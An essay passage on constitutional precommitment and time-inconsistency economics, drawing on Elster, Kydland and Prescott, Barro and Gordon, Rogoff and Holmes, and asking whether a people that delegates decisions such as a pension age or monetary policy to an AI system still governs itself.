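# Constitutional precommitment and democratic self-binding as a model for delegating decisions to AI

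## From Ulysses to constitutions to AI: the idea of binding oneself

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now to make a particular later choice impossible, harder or slower for oneself. The economist Thomas Schelling, in one of the Tanner Lectures, gives the example of putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room. Political writers have long used the same idea to explain constitutions. Most constitutions entrench some rules, making them harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote or a long wait. Entrenchment looks odd in a democracy because it can stop today's majority from doing what it wants. Defenders of the precommitment view reply that the people bound themselves while thinking clearly, to guard against a later time when they would not be.

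A people can also bind itself by giving a decision to a body that it cannot easily overrule, such as a court or an independent central bank. An AI system might one day be such a body. The details of the old argument for constitutions determine whether it could justify giving an AI that role, and whether a people that did so would still govern itself. Most of the argument's imagery comes from a single episode in Greek poetry.

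### The story and Spinoza's use of it

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) about the Sirens, whose song bewitches every sailor who hears it and lures them to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew must first tie him hand and foot to the mast.

Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want something ruinous, so he orders his men in advance to tie him tighter if he begs to be untied. Dickinson College Commentaries notes that he shares Circe's instructions with the crew because he thinks it wrong that only one or two should know. When he hears the song, he nods and frowns at the men to let him go, but they keep rowing, and two of them get up and add more cords. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take the wax from their ears and untie him. They don't need to judge whether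 he has come back to his senses or form an opinion about the Sirens, because Ulysses has given them a mandatory instruction, an order that leaves the person who carries it out nothing to decide.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza applied the story of Ulysses to kings in his *Political Treatise*. He wanted to explain how subjects could owe a king absolute obedience while some laws stood so firm that even the king could not repeal them. In a passage that *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes at length, Spinoza treats the fundamental laws as "the king's permanent decrees". A minister who refuses a command that breaks those laws is therefore obeying the king, just as Ulysses' comrades obeyed him by ignoring his threats. Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked them afterwards, and that kings usually do something similar when they tell judges to show no one favour in administering justice,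 not even the king, if he commands something they know to be against established law.

Spinoza moves from sailors to judges without remarking on the change, but judges have the harder job. Any sailor can see whether a man is asking to be untied, while judges have to work out whether a command conflicts with the law, and honest judges may disagree.

### What counts as binding oneself

The modern analysis comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979, revised 1984). Elster was mainly interested in individuals who are weak, know that they are weak, and reach by a roundabout route what a perfectly rational person would do directly. He gave no one-line definition of binding oneself. He gave five conditions instead, which Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a doctoral dissertation on constitutional precommitment, sets out in his wording. In substance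 they are these:

1. A person carries out one decision at an earlier time in order to make it more probable that she will carry out another decision later. The purpose is essential. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes so that he will run out has bound himself. A smoker who forgets her packet at home has not, although neither of them smokes that day.
2. If the earlier act changes the set of options available later, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one. Something has to drop out. Going without now in order to have more later only adds options, so it does not count.
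3. The earlier decision must set up some causal process in the external world. This rules out what Elster calls "decisions to decide". He doubts that a fresh resolution will do much for someone whose resolutions have failed before.
4. The resistance to the earlier act must be smaller than the resistance that the later decision would have met without it. Submitting to the ropes in quiet water is easy, and refusing the Sirens is not. A smoker who prepares to quit with a gym regime that demands as much willpower as quitting has gained nothing.
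5. Binding oneself must be something one does, not something one fails to do. Elster's reason is that a person's wish to stay in some state is no evidence that she would freely have entered it.

The second condition is less strict than it can look. Rothwell points to Elster's own example of a man who tells his friends that he will stop smoking. The man can still smoke, but he can no longer do so without sarcastic comments, and for Elster losing that option is enough. This matters for politics because a determined legislature can always tear up a constitution, so if binding required strict impossibility, no constitution would ever bind anyone. In 1979 Elster thought that making an act physically impossible was usually unfeasible or too expensive. He rated two other methods higher: changing the rewards attached to an act and changing one's own desires.

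The third condition is more open to dispute. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, recasts Ulysses as an office worker who walks home past a bar called the Sirens and decides in advance to wave to his friends and keep going. As Verbeek reads him, Elster holds that people prefer whatever they choose, so a Ulysses who has come to prefer the bar will go in unless something outside him prevents it, such as having taken another road. Verbeek thinks this overlooks the fact that Ulysses settled on a plan when he had time to think, which gives him a reason to stick to it. Both accounts seem to apply to politics, where some people keep to a constitution because they fear the consequences of breaking it and others because they regard the question as closed.

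The fifth condition makes the list awkward to apply to whole countries, because people who merely go on living under rules they inherited have not bound themselves in Elster's sense.

### Reasons and devices

Having fewer options is normally a loss, so people need a reason to give some up. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of Elster's second book on self-binding, gives passion, change of preference and time inconsistency as reasons.

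In Homer, Ulysses binds himself to guard against passion. *Explaining Social Behavior* (Elster, 2007) gives another example of this motive, quoting the Roman philosopher Seneca's remark that people who cannot hold their wine ask their friends to remove them from the feast. Another reason to bind oneself is time inconsistency, which is less a matter of passion. A plan that is best when made stops being the preferred choice when the time comes to carry it out, though nothing unforeseen has happened. For example, someone makes a dental appointment in good faith but wants to cancel as the day approaches. Elster's remedy is to authorise the dentist to charge double for a missed visit.

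A foreseen change of preference is the weakest of these reasons. Verbeek's office worker expects to remain rational on the way home, but to value dinner with his wife less, and an evening with his friends more, by the time he reaches the bar. Verbeek compares him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark would be foolish to take precautions against the change he foresees, since what is good for a boy of eleven may not be good for one of sixteen. Binding oneself therefore requires grounds for distrusting the later judgement, not just foresight that it will differ. An electorate that changes its mind after fifteen years may resemble Mark more than Ulysses.

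The simplest way to bind oneself is to remove the option, as savers do when they join a Christmas club that allows no early withdrawals. One can also attach a penalty to the option, as Charles de Gaulle did when he told all his friends that he was giving up smoking, so that a relapse would embarrass him. A drinker can impose a delay by keeping the liquor in a safe with a timer. Elster also lists keeping oneself ignorant that an option exists, and the wax in the crew's ears works in much the same way.

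People often rely on others to hold them to a commitment, and its success then depends on those helpers. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, an opium addict, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force. When the craving came, Coleridge announced an unforeseen emergency, told the man to disregard whatever he had said before, and threatened to have him prosecuted for assault. Mao Zedong ordered his staff to ignore anything he said after taking sleeping pills. One night, after taking them, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted, and Mao said they did. Elster concludes that the helper must be independent of the person who gives the instruction, who will otherwise revoke it. But the earlier instruction is not always the wiser one. Mao's invitation began the thaw between China and the United States, and an aide who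 followed the standing order would have blocked it.

Elster considers organisations more reliable than hired men. His best example is an addiction centre in Denver that treated doctors who used cocaine. A doctor could write a letter to the State Board of Medical Examiners, confessing to drug use and asking the board to revoke the doctor's licence. The centre kept the letter and posted it if the doctor tested positive. To get the letter back, the doctor had to submit a notarised withdrawal and wait two weeks. The doctor could cancel the withdrawal during that time, and any new attempt meant another two-week wait. Many doctors started the procedure, but all of them cancelled before the two weeks were up. The scheme is impressive because doctors were free to leave if they still wanted to after two weeks, so the centre could tell a craving from a considered decision without judging the doctor's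 state of mind.

Such an arrangement can fail. A Norwegian law lets people commit themselves irreversibly to three weeks in a psychiatric institution. According to Elster, the law does not work, because the doctors have a right to hold the patient but no duty to do so.

### From one person to a people

John Potter Stockton, an American senator, wrote in 1871 that constitutions are "chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Elster extended the idea to politics in 1979, briefly and tentatively. He thought that a direct democracy, or one in which voters could recall their representatives at any time, would zigzag between policies and constantly reopen old plans. On this view, periodic elections look like a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness, because they must wait before they can choose another government. Politicians are tempted to put unpopular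 measures at the start of a term and popular ones at the end. Elster took up the economist Assar Lindbeck's suggestion that elections at random intervals would remove this temptation, and he thought that such elections might bind both voters and politicians.

The independent central bank has become another common example. Britain's Labour government made the Bank of England independent in 1997, and the economist John Kay compares the chancellor of the exchequer to Ulysses and the committee that sets interest rates to the crew, who cannot hear the Sirens. But Kay doubts that the chancellor, Gordon Brown, was mainly trying to bind himself, and Elster later withdrew his claim about constitutions, partly because their makers so often bind other people.

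### Putting an AI system in the crew's place

How far an AI system could play the crew's part depends on how much a people leaves it to decide. In fixed-rule delegation, the system executes a formula, as the rowers followed Ulysses's orders. In standard-applying delegation, it interprets a stated principle, as Spinoza's judges interpret established law. In open-ended delegation, it chooses the policy itself. Homer's story has no equivalent of open-ended delegation, which would have required Ulysses to let his men choose the ship's course and restrain him if he objected.

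Imagine a country where people are living longer and pensions cost more each year. Every government accepts that the pension age should rise but puts off the increase as an election approaches. The country votes to have an AI system set the pension age for the next twenty years. Parliament can change or end the arrangement only if two-thirds of its members vote to do so in two successive parliaments, so a general election must fall between the two votes.

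The voters could write this law in any of the three degrees. They could fix a formula that adds a set number of months to the pension age for each year added to life expectancy. They could require workers and pensioners to share the cost fairly, and let the system work out what pension age that requires. Or they could give the system no formula or principle, and accept whatever age it selects.

Like Ulysses, the voters foresee a lapse, in their case the government's loss of nerve before elections. Their law corresponds to the order he gave beforehand, the two-thirds rule to the ropes, and the AI system to the crew. The binding ends after twenty years, or sooner if two parliaments insist. On the day of the vote, the arrangement also seems to meet Elster's conditions, because the voters act deliberately, set up a mechanism outside themselves, and give up the option of changing the pension age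 by an ordinary majority.

The comparison with Ulysses fits less well as the years pass. Ulysses was tied up only while his crew rowed past the Sirens, and he had given the order himself. In the invented country, a child who is five at the time of the vote reaches voting age at eighteen, then lives for seven years under a parliament that cannot change the pension age by a simple majority. Suppose that in the twelfth year 60 per cent of the members of parliament want a lower age for people in heavy manual work. They are calm, they have studied the figures, and they have just won an election on the issue. The pension age still stays where the AI system set it. Self-government means that a people rules over its own officials and laws, with each citizen counted as an equal. The question is whether this people, which chose the arrangement by a free vote and kept a way out, still governs itself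 on pensions.

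## Why a people might bind itself: time inconsistency

The members of parliament who want a lower pension age for manual workers are calm and well informed, so comparing them to Ulysses at the mast cannot justify overruling them. If their country was right to bind itself, the reason must be something other than protection against passion. Economists have studied such reasons for half a century under the name of time inconsistency, and they make a good case that a people can gain by binding itself. But on their account, the gain sometimes depends on overruling people who have made no mistake, and a delegate who always does what the people currently want cannot deliver it.

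### Passion, present bias and incentives

Passion fades by itself, so a delay is often enough to keep people from acting on it, as it was with the two-week wait at the Denver addiction centre. A constitution can guard against panic in the same way by making the legislature wait a year before it repeals a basic right.

*Ulysses Revisited* distinguishes two varieties of time inconsistency. One is present bias, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose she values anything that comes later than today at 60 per cent of its face value, however much later it comes. She takes £10 today over £15 tomorrow, because the £15 is worth only £9 to her. Between £10 in a hundred days and £15 in a hundred and one, she chooses to wait, because she values them at £6 and £9. On the hundredth day, she will want to take the £10 instead. This isn't a passing mood, since she would choose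 the same way on any other day. She can prevent the reversal by committing to the £15 early, while both payments are still in the future.

Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. He compared the choices they made two days ahead with those they made when the work was imminent, and found far more present bias when the consequence was certain than when it was risky. But people who favor the present do not always want help resisting it, and some who want money now would resent being stopped. Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out that a preference for the present need not involve inconsistency or any wish for commitment.

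Incentives can undo a plan even when nobody is passionate or biased. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once people have, protecting them is worth the cost of dams and levees. People would live elsewhere if they knew the government would never protect the plain, but they know it will, so they build there and army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented something, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government with that policy would soon have few new inventions.

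Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if at every date it is the best choice, given what has already happened and that policymakers will go on choosing in the same way. In their two-period version, a government that chooses like this ignores how its second-period policy affected what people did in the first period, when they had to guess what that policy would be, because by the second period those decisions have already been made. The consistent policy is therefore the best one overall only if people's earlier decisions did not depend on the later policy, or if those decisions did not affect society's welfare.

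The policymaker in this story takes the whole future into account when choosing his actions and knows the size and timing of their effects, and everyone agrees on what society should aim for. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says it was surprising that time inconsistency arises even under these conditions, among households with identical tastes. It is easier to see why citizens complain of a greedy despot or of a government caught between conflicting groups.

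Ulysses' later wish was foolish, but the later decision to build levees is correct, because once families live on the flood plain, refusing to protect them would be cruel and wasteful. The ropes would have held Ulysses whether or not the Sirens knew about them. Binding a democratic government in the flood plain case helps only because it changes what people do beforehand, so they have to know about the commitment and believe the government will keep it.

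Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes commitments that guard against a shift in preferences from those that guard against an incentive to renege. He adds two other purposes, preventing free-riding on a common effort and making collective decisions more stable. He concludes that Elster's definition, which is based on rationality over time, is too narrow.

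A defender of the invented pension law could appeal to incentives. Workers who expect parliament to relent will save less and plan to retire early. By the time the higher retirement age takes effect, so many of them will depend on an early pension that relenting will be the kinder policy. If they had believed the commitment, they would have saved more. On this argument, the country may have been right to bind itself even if the calm majority in the twelfth year is right about what is best at that point.

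### The inflation model

Economists usually illustrate time inconsistency with inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, assume a policymaker who shares the public's preferences. Taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so unemployment is normally higher than it should be. Unexpected inflation reduces it for a while, which gives the policymaker a reason to inflate more than the public expects.

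In a simplified version of their model, society's loss in each period is

π² + b(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The weight b measures how much society cares about employment compared with stable prices, and k is the amount of surprise inflation that would bring employment up to the level society wants. Let b be 0.5 and k be 4.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, the loss is 0.5 × 4², or 8. But once people have agreed their wages on the strength of the promise, the government can reduce the loss to 5.33, the lowest it can reach, by breaking the promise and setting inflation at 1.33 per cent. People can work this out too, so they will not expect zero. If they expect 1.33 per cent, the government's best choice is 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, its best choice is 1.93. Expected and actual inflation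 are equal at 2 per cent, which is b times k, and there the government has no further reason to surprise anyone. Employment is then the same as if the government had kept its promise, but inflation is higher and society's loss is 12 instead of 8.

| What people expect | What the government does | Inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps its promise | 0% | 8 |
| 0% | Breaks its promise by surprise | 1.33% | 5.33 |
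| 2% | Does what people expect | 2% | 12 |
| 2% | Holds inflation at zero anyway | 0% | 18 |

Good intentions don't solve this problem. If a government resolves to hold inflation at zero while people still expect 2 per cent, it puts people out of work and its loss is 18. Barro and Gordon say that advising such a government to keep prices stable is like advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs.

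The temptation would disappear if k were zero, so a country could try to remove the taxes and other distortions that hold employment down instead of binding itself. Barro and Gordon doubt that any feasible tax policy would remove them all. They also show that a government has a second reason to create surprise inflation, which is that it shrinks the real value of what the government owes. Index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, remove this second temptation.

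A government might also keep its promise to protect its reputation. If people who have seen one broken promise expect 2 per cent ever after, a government that breaks its promise gains 2.67 once but loses an extra 4 in every later period. It will therefore keep its word if it values the next period at more than 40 per cent of the present one. A government that expects to lose the next election may not value the next period that much. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon work out a case in which reputation produces a result between the discretionary one and the ideal one, and closer to the discretionary one the more heavily the policymaker discounts the future.

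It is easier to show that commitment helps than to measure how much. Barro and Gordon admitted that economists had no convincing account of why inflation is very costly, and they left out the cost of setting up and enforcing a commitment. More recently, *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, puts a central bank that cannot commit into a standard modern model of the economy and finds a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

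### A delegate who disagrees with the public

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed that society appoint a central banker who does not share its objective and puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation. In the formula above, this banker has a smaller b than society. If the banker's b is 0.1, people correctly expect inflation of 0.4 per cent. Society's loss, calculated with its own b of 0.5, is then 8.16 instead of 12.

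In his 1986 paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes a Congress that appoints a conservative central banker and then complains that he keeps interest rates too high. The complaint is sincere, because once people have signed their contracts, Congress would prefer more inflation. But it reappoints him, because people expect less inflation next year if they know he will be in charge.

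The banker's stubbornness does harm when something unexpected happens. Rogoff's example is a country that must prepare for war and needs to inflate away some of its debt, but has a central bank that cares only about inflation. The same problem arises in the model. Suppose that in each period, after people have formed their expectations, a shock raises or lowers employment with equal probability. A policymaker with society's weights offsets a third of the shock, the conservative banker offsets about a tenth, and a banker who cares only about inflation offsets none of it. The table gives society's average loss, with the size of the shocks measured in points of surprise inflation.

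| Who sets policy | No shocks | Shocks of 2 | Shocks of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with society's weights (b = 0.5) | 12 | 13.33 | 24 |
| Conservative banker (b = 0.1) | 8.16 | 9.85 | 23.33 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (b = 0) | 8 | 10 | 26 |

A central banker who cares only about inflation is the best delegate only when there are no economic shocks, and if shocks are large enough, he is worse than no delegate at all. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal delegate puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

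Rogoff takes seriously the objection that a legislature would overrule the bank as soon as the two really disagreed. He answers that legislatures are slow, because they hold hearings and debates and have members who gain from delay. Surprise inflation has only short-lived effects, so he argues that even a revocable charter is useful if revoking it takes time. A people can therefore get the benefit without binding itself for long. But the commitment needs to last longer when people plan further ahead. They plan for retirement over decades, so the same reasoning would support a much longer commitment on pensions, which would bind more people who had no part in making it.

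Sánchez-Cuenca argues that giving a delegate more autonomy makes a people's commitment more credible but also makes the delegate more likely to use its power against them. He thinks that the technical case for independent central banks is flawed and that these banks impoverish democracy. The time-inconsistency model shows only that such a delegate can help, not how well independent central banks have actually performed.

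### Citizens who differ in patience

In the inflation model, society has a single set of preferences. Real citizens disagree about many things, including how long they are willing to wait, and this difference in patience is enough to make a group inconsistent over time.

Suppose two citizens share a fund. For one, a benefit loses half its value with each period of delay, and for the other it loses a tenth. They must choose between 10 now and 13 next period, and they decide by averaging their valuations. The 13 is worth 11.7 to the patient citizen, who wants to wait, and 6.5 to the impatient one, who does not. The average is 9.1, so the group takes the 10. If the same two payments are ten periods further off, the group prefers the 13. The impatient citizen would still rather have the 10, but at that distance either payment is worth less than a hundredth of a unit to him, so his view barely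 affects the average. Once the ten periods have passed, the group will want to reverse its decision, although neither citizen has changed his mind.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that whenever citizens discount the future at different rates, adding up their valuations gives the group a present bias. Using a fixed compromise rate instead can make the group choose an option that every citizen likes less than the alternative. Suppose one citizen cares only about the present, another cares equally about all periods, and the group discounts by half each period. Offered either 10, 10 and 10 over three periods or 11, 4 and 16, both citizens prefer the second. But at the group's rate the first is worth 17.5 and the second 17, so the group chooses the first. Jackson and Yariv also prove that a collective ranking which respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent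 must use one citizen's discount rate and ignore everyone who has a different one.

Majority voting can also produce a cycle. If we add a third citizen who discounts by half, and a third option of 12, 4 and 13, one majority prefers 11, 4 and 16 to the level stream of tens, another prefers 12, 4 and 13 to 11, 4 and 16, and a third prefers the level stream to 12, 4 and 13. Every plan loses to one of the others, and the citizen with middling patience does not decide the outcome as a median voter would.

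For this group, a commitment settles a disagreement between citizens, whereas for Ulysses it guarded against a moment of weakness. In the two-person example, the patient citizen gets his way if they bind themselves ten periods ahead; otherwise the impatient one does. The patient citizen could make the commitment fair by paying the impatient one, who would give up his say over so distant a choice for a tiny sum today. Both would be better off by their own standards, but a citizen who joins the group in the ninth period would not have been paid.

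Jackson and Yariv also report an experiment in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty people at a laboratory in Los Angeles made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three. The experimenters gave the group members different discount rates by varying what tokens of different colours were worth to them, so nobody had to wait for money. Three quarters of the sixty showed a present bias, and only one was time-consistent. About a third acted as if they were simply adding up the members' payoffs, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

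*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) disputes what this proves. The participants made one-off choices between streams of tokens. Testing time consistency requires giving a group its first payment and then asking the participant to choose again, which the experimenters did not do. The experiment showed that people rank a pair of options differently when both are further in the future, which Millner and Heal consider a separate property.

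They also found a way round the theorem. A group can be time-consistent without a dictator if the weight it gives each citizen changes over time, in proportion to that citizen's own discounting. If the two citizens with the shared fund start as equals, the impatient one's share of the weight must fall to 36 per cent after one period and to less than 0.3 per cent after ten.

Whether that is unfair depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers on a wild decade, and then a planner who treats the twins equally at every date gives her some of Bertha's savings. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. In their other example, a country finds oil and each generation decides how much to extract. Later citizens have had no earlier share, and Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh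 its own members' opinions afresh. A democracy that gives every citizen an equal vote at every election, regardless of what that citizen got from earlier ones, is close to using the fixed weights that produce reversals.

### Why serving current wishes does not bind

These economists were writing about governments and households, but their models apply directly to AI. Suppose an AI system sets monetary policy and is instructed to minimise society's own loss function afresh in every period, with b at 0.5 and k at 4. People who know the instructions will expect 2 per cent inflation, the system will deliver it, and society will lose 12, as it did under a well-meaning government. A more capable system would do no better, because Kydland and Prescott's policymaker already understood the effects of his actions. On the flood plain, such a system would build excellent levees, but people would still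 move in behind them.

Likewise, a system that consulted the two citizens about their fund in every period and averaged their answers would plan to wait for the 13 but take the 10 when the time came. Millner and Heal's proof that fixed weights lead to reversals is the closest formal support for this point, although they do not discuss machines.

In the inflation model, the system would not solve this problem by asking people what they want for the future as well as for the present. Each year, people would answer that they want one last round of surprise inflation that year and zero inflation from the next year on.

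A delegate meant to bind a people must therefore depart from the people's current wishes. It can carry out an earlier decision, as Ulysses' crew did, or pursue an objective that differs from the people's own, as Rogoff's banker does. Designers might have good democratic reasons to make an AI system as responsive as possible to current opinion, but doing so would remove the one feature that could justify appointing it to uphold a commitment.

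### Commitment and flexibility

If nothing new could ever happen, the best commitment would leave no choices open. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much choice to leave when circumstances can change. It considers a person who decides in advance how free she will be to spend her savings. Later she will learn how badly she needs money, but she will also be tempted to spend too much. In advance, she values spending c now and keeping k for later (a different k from the one in the inflation model) at θU(c) + W(k), where θ is how urgent her need turns out to be. When the time comes, she acts on θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1 and reduces the weight she gives the future. Only she can observe θ, so nobody else can tell whether she needs a large withdrawal or merely wants it.

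The right amount of freedom depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how much her needs vary. Suppose θ can be either 0.8 or 1.2, so the ratio of low to high need is two thirds. If β is below two thirds, the best plan fixes one level of saving whatever her needs. If β is close enough to 1, the plan can give her exactly what she would have chosen in advance for each level of need. For values of β in between, the best plan varies with her needs but has to make some allowance for temptation.

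When needs vary continuously, the best plan always treats everyone above some level of urgency alike. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to require a minimum level of saving and leave people free to save more. The paper applies the same analysis to a constitution for public spending, where whoever is in office values government spending more than citizens do. The equivalent rule is a spending cap, with free choice below it. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study the same trade-off for a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public does not.

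Amador and colleagues add that commitment and flexibility conflict only because the shocks are private. If an outside party could observe and verify the shocks, people could write them into the commitment itself and lose nothing. An AI system might sometimes be that outside party. The country with the pension law could have instructed an AI to identify from health records any occupations whose workers become disabled early, and to lower the pension age in those occupations. The majority in the twelfth year might then have had its lower pension age without a vote.

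But θ measures how much people need the money now, which no register records, and the people who could report it are the ones being tempted. However well the system processes data, it would still have to decide how much to trust what they report.

The inflation model suggests another way a designed delegate might improve on a human one. Rogoff's banker handles shocks badly because the banker puts a different weight on inflation than society does. Suppose instead that the delegate has society's own b of 0.5 but aims only for the normal level of employment, so its k is zero. It has no reason to surprise anyone, so people expect zero inflation, and it offsets as much of each shock as society would want. Society's average loss is 8 without shocks, 9.33 with shocks of 2 and 20 with shocks of 6. No delegate in the earlier table does better in any column. It would be hard to find a person with exactly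 these preferences, but it might be easier to write them into an AI system's instructions.

The public would still have to believe that the system acts on those instructions. Rogoff reports a similar objection to his proposal, that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. He replies that it may be enough to know which candidates are more likely to be conservative, judging by their careers, friends and past statements. The public would need some other kind of evidence about an AI system.

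Rogoff also doubts that anyone can write a complete set of instructions. He notes that economists in 1960 knew much less about how to respond to an oil shock than they did in the 1980s. A clause vague enough to cover unforeseen events invites abuse, and a law with very many conditions is hard for the public to monitor.

An AI system could apply a list of conditions far too long for any committee, and this would still be fixed-rule delegation. But when something happens that the list does not cover, the system must either follow a rule that no longer fits or judge for itself what the rule was for. If it uses judgement, the people are relying on it to interpret their purpose correctly as well as to resist temptation. And since a commitment works by changing what people expect, they must be able to tell a justified exception from a broken promise. They can check a spending cap against the published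 accounts, but if a rule has ten thousand conditions, they may have to rely on the system's own report of whether it complied.

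## What binding makes possible: Holmes's enabling view

In the flood plain and inflation cases, a people gives up an option it already has and gets a better result in return. The American political theorist Stephen Holmes goes further and claims that some constraints create the power they seem to limit. If he is right, a people with no binding rules could not decide anything, so it would have no freedom to lose. Holmes was answering a complaint as old as modern constitutions, that they let past generations rule the living.

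### The dead and the living

After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. A century later, Edmund Burke cited this as proof that the English had given up any right to choose their governors. Thomas Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791), replied that no generation owns the ones that follow it, and that "governing beyond the grave" is the most insolent of tyrannies.

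Paine thought an old law could still be valid because the living could repeal it and had chosen not to. Only a law that forbids its own repeal loses this defence. An entrenched law falls somewhere in between. If 60 per cent of a parliament wants to repeal it but the constitution requires two thirds, its survival is weak evidence that the living consent to it.

Thomas Jefferson had gone further two years earlier, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789). He held that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", which means that they may use it during their lives but may not burden it for those who come after. To calculate how long a generation lasts, he took a mortality table by the naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society where that many people are born every year and die at those ages. Of the 348,417 people over 21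 alive at any moment in this society, half would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are gone. Jefferson concluded that every public debt, law and constitution expires after about nineteen years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

His main concern was debt. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa at no interest for nineteen years and 12.5 per cent a year for ever after, then spending the money on food and drink. He saw no reason why the next generation of French people should pay.

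Jefferson also rejected the reply that a power of repeal leaves the living as free as an expiry date would. He argued that the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal, so a law with an end date is easier to manage than one that must be repealed. The hypothetical pension law lasts twenty years, which nearly meets his limit, but its two-thirds rule adds another obstacle to repeal.

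In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison replied that a constitution that expired on a fixed date would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each renewal would breed factions and might leave the country with no government. He argued that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and those who enjoy the improvements can fairly be asked to pay for them. Debts from a war to repel a conqueror, for example, were incurred partly for the benefit of people not yet born. He also worried about letting ordinary laws expire, because most property rights depend on them. As the nineteenth year approached, property would lose value and people would have less reason to do long-term work. He added that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a bad law would also stop a legislature from renewing a good one in time.

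Madison's most searching objection concerned majority rule. Jefferson assumed that the will of the majority binds everyone. Madison thought this rule came from an agreement, made for convenience, to which everyone must originally have assented. Unless silence counts as assent, no majority can bind people who come of age later until they expressly agree or the whole society unanimously readopts its laws. A generation that rejected everything it inherited would therefore also reject majority rule, and Jefferson's living majority would have no authority over the minority.

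Madison's objection doesn't depend on tacit assent, which is a weak foundation since, as Sánchez-Cuenca points out, people may put up with a constitution only because replacing it is too hard. Even people who want to start afresh need some rule for deciding how, and they cannot have chosen that rule by using it.

### Rules that create a power

Holmes (1988) makes a similar argument in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. He begins by asking why a nation that rests its laws on consent would tie itself to an old agreement designed to be hard to change. A familiar answer compares the constitution to Peter sober and the electorate to Peter drunk. Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, explains that Holmes moves away from this comparison and from the one with Ulysses. Holmes thinks people have reason to bind themselves even if they never become irrational.

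Holmes writes that "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands," because a crowd has no will of its own until it has settled on a way of deciding. People who reopen the procedure every time they dislike a result will never reach a final decision. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore give later generations a settled way of deciding, which those generations could not easily create for themselves.

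The three citizens with different degrees of patience show how this works. Each of their three plans for the shared fund loses to another by a majority, so if anyone can call a new vote at any time, a majority will always want to overturn the last decision. Suppose they adopt a rule that they vote on two plans, put the winner against the third, and then stop. This rule constrains them by forbidding another vote that two of the three would want, but it also lets them reach a final decision, which they couldn't do before.

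Holmes compares such rules to those of grammar or of a game. A ban on smoking restricts something people could do without the rule, whereas the rule that bishops move diagonally helps make chess possible, and players don't feel less free because of it. Similarly, people can't elect a president until some rule settles what counts as a vote and how many votes are enough.

Holmes also claims more broadly that people can give up choice in some matters to get what they want in others. Consani reports that one of Holmes's examples is the minimum wage. A worker barred from accepting less than the minimum loses an option, but she may be better able to get the wage she wants. Holmes says a constitution is meant to serve "future aims currently unknown". Ulysses knew that he wanted to hear the song and live, but people who write an electoral law do not know what later voters will use it for.

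The sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin championed absolute monarchy, yet he held that a king could not sell off the royal domain or ordinarily tax his subjects without their consent. Holmes (1997) devotes a chapter of *Passions and Constraint* to him, and argues more generally that limits on arbitrary power can make a state better at mobilising resources. A king who cannot give away his lands keeps the income from them, and people are more willing to lend to him if he cannot seize their property.

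Sánchez-Cuenca retells a similar case from seventeenth-century England, which he takes from Douglass North and Barry Weingast. A king who could raise money at will had good reason to restrain himself in peacetime, because he would need his subjects' cooperation for years to come. But he knew from experience that in a war he would take what he needed, so he had reason to bind himself while still at peace.

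Bodin's king is more like the government in the inflation model than like a chess player. He could rule without the limit, though less effectively, whereas the three citizens could not decide at all without theirs. A defender of a limit like the king's has to show that it increases his power by enough to be worth the loss. Wikisum's *Holmes*, a set of old student notes, lists the separation of powers among Holmes's enabling rules because it clarifies who is responsible for what and lets officials specialise. Its benefits also have to be shown, since some divisions of power presumably just cause delay.

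### Taking a question off the table

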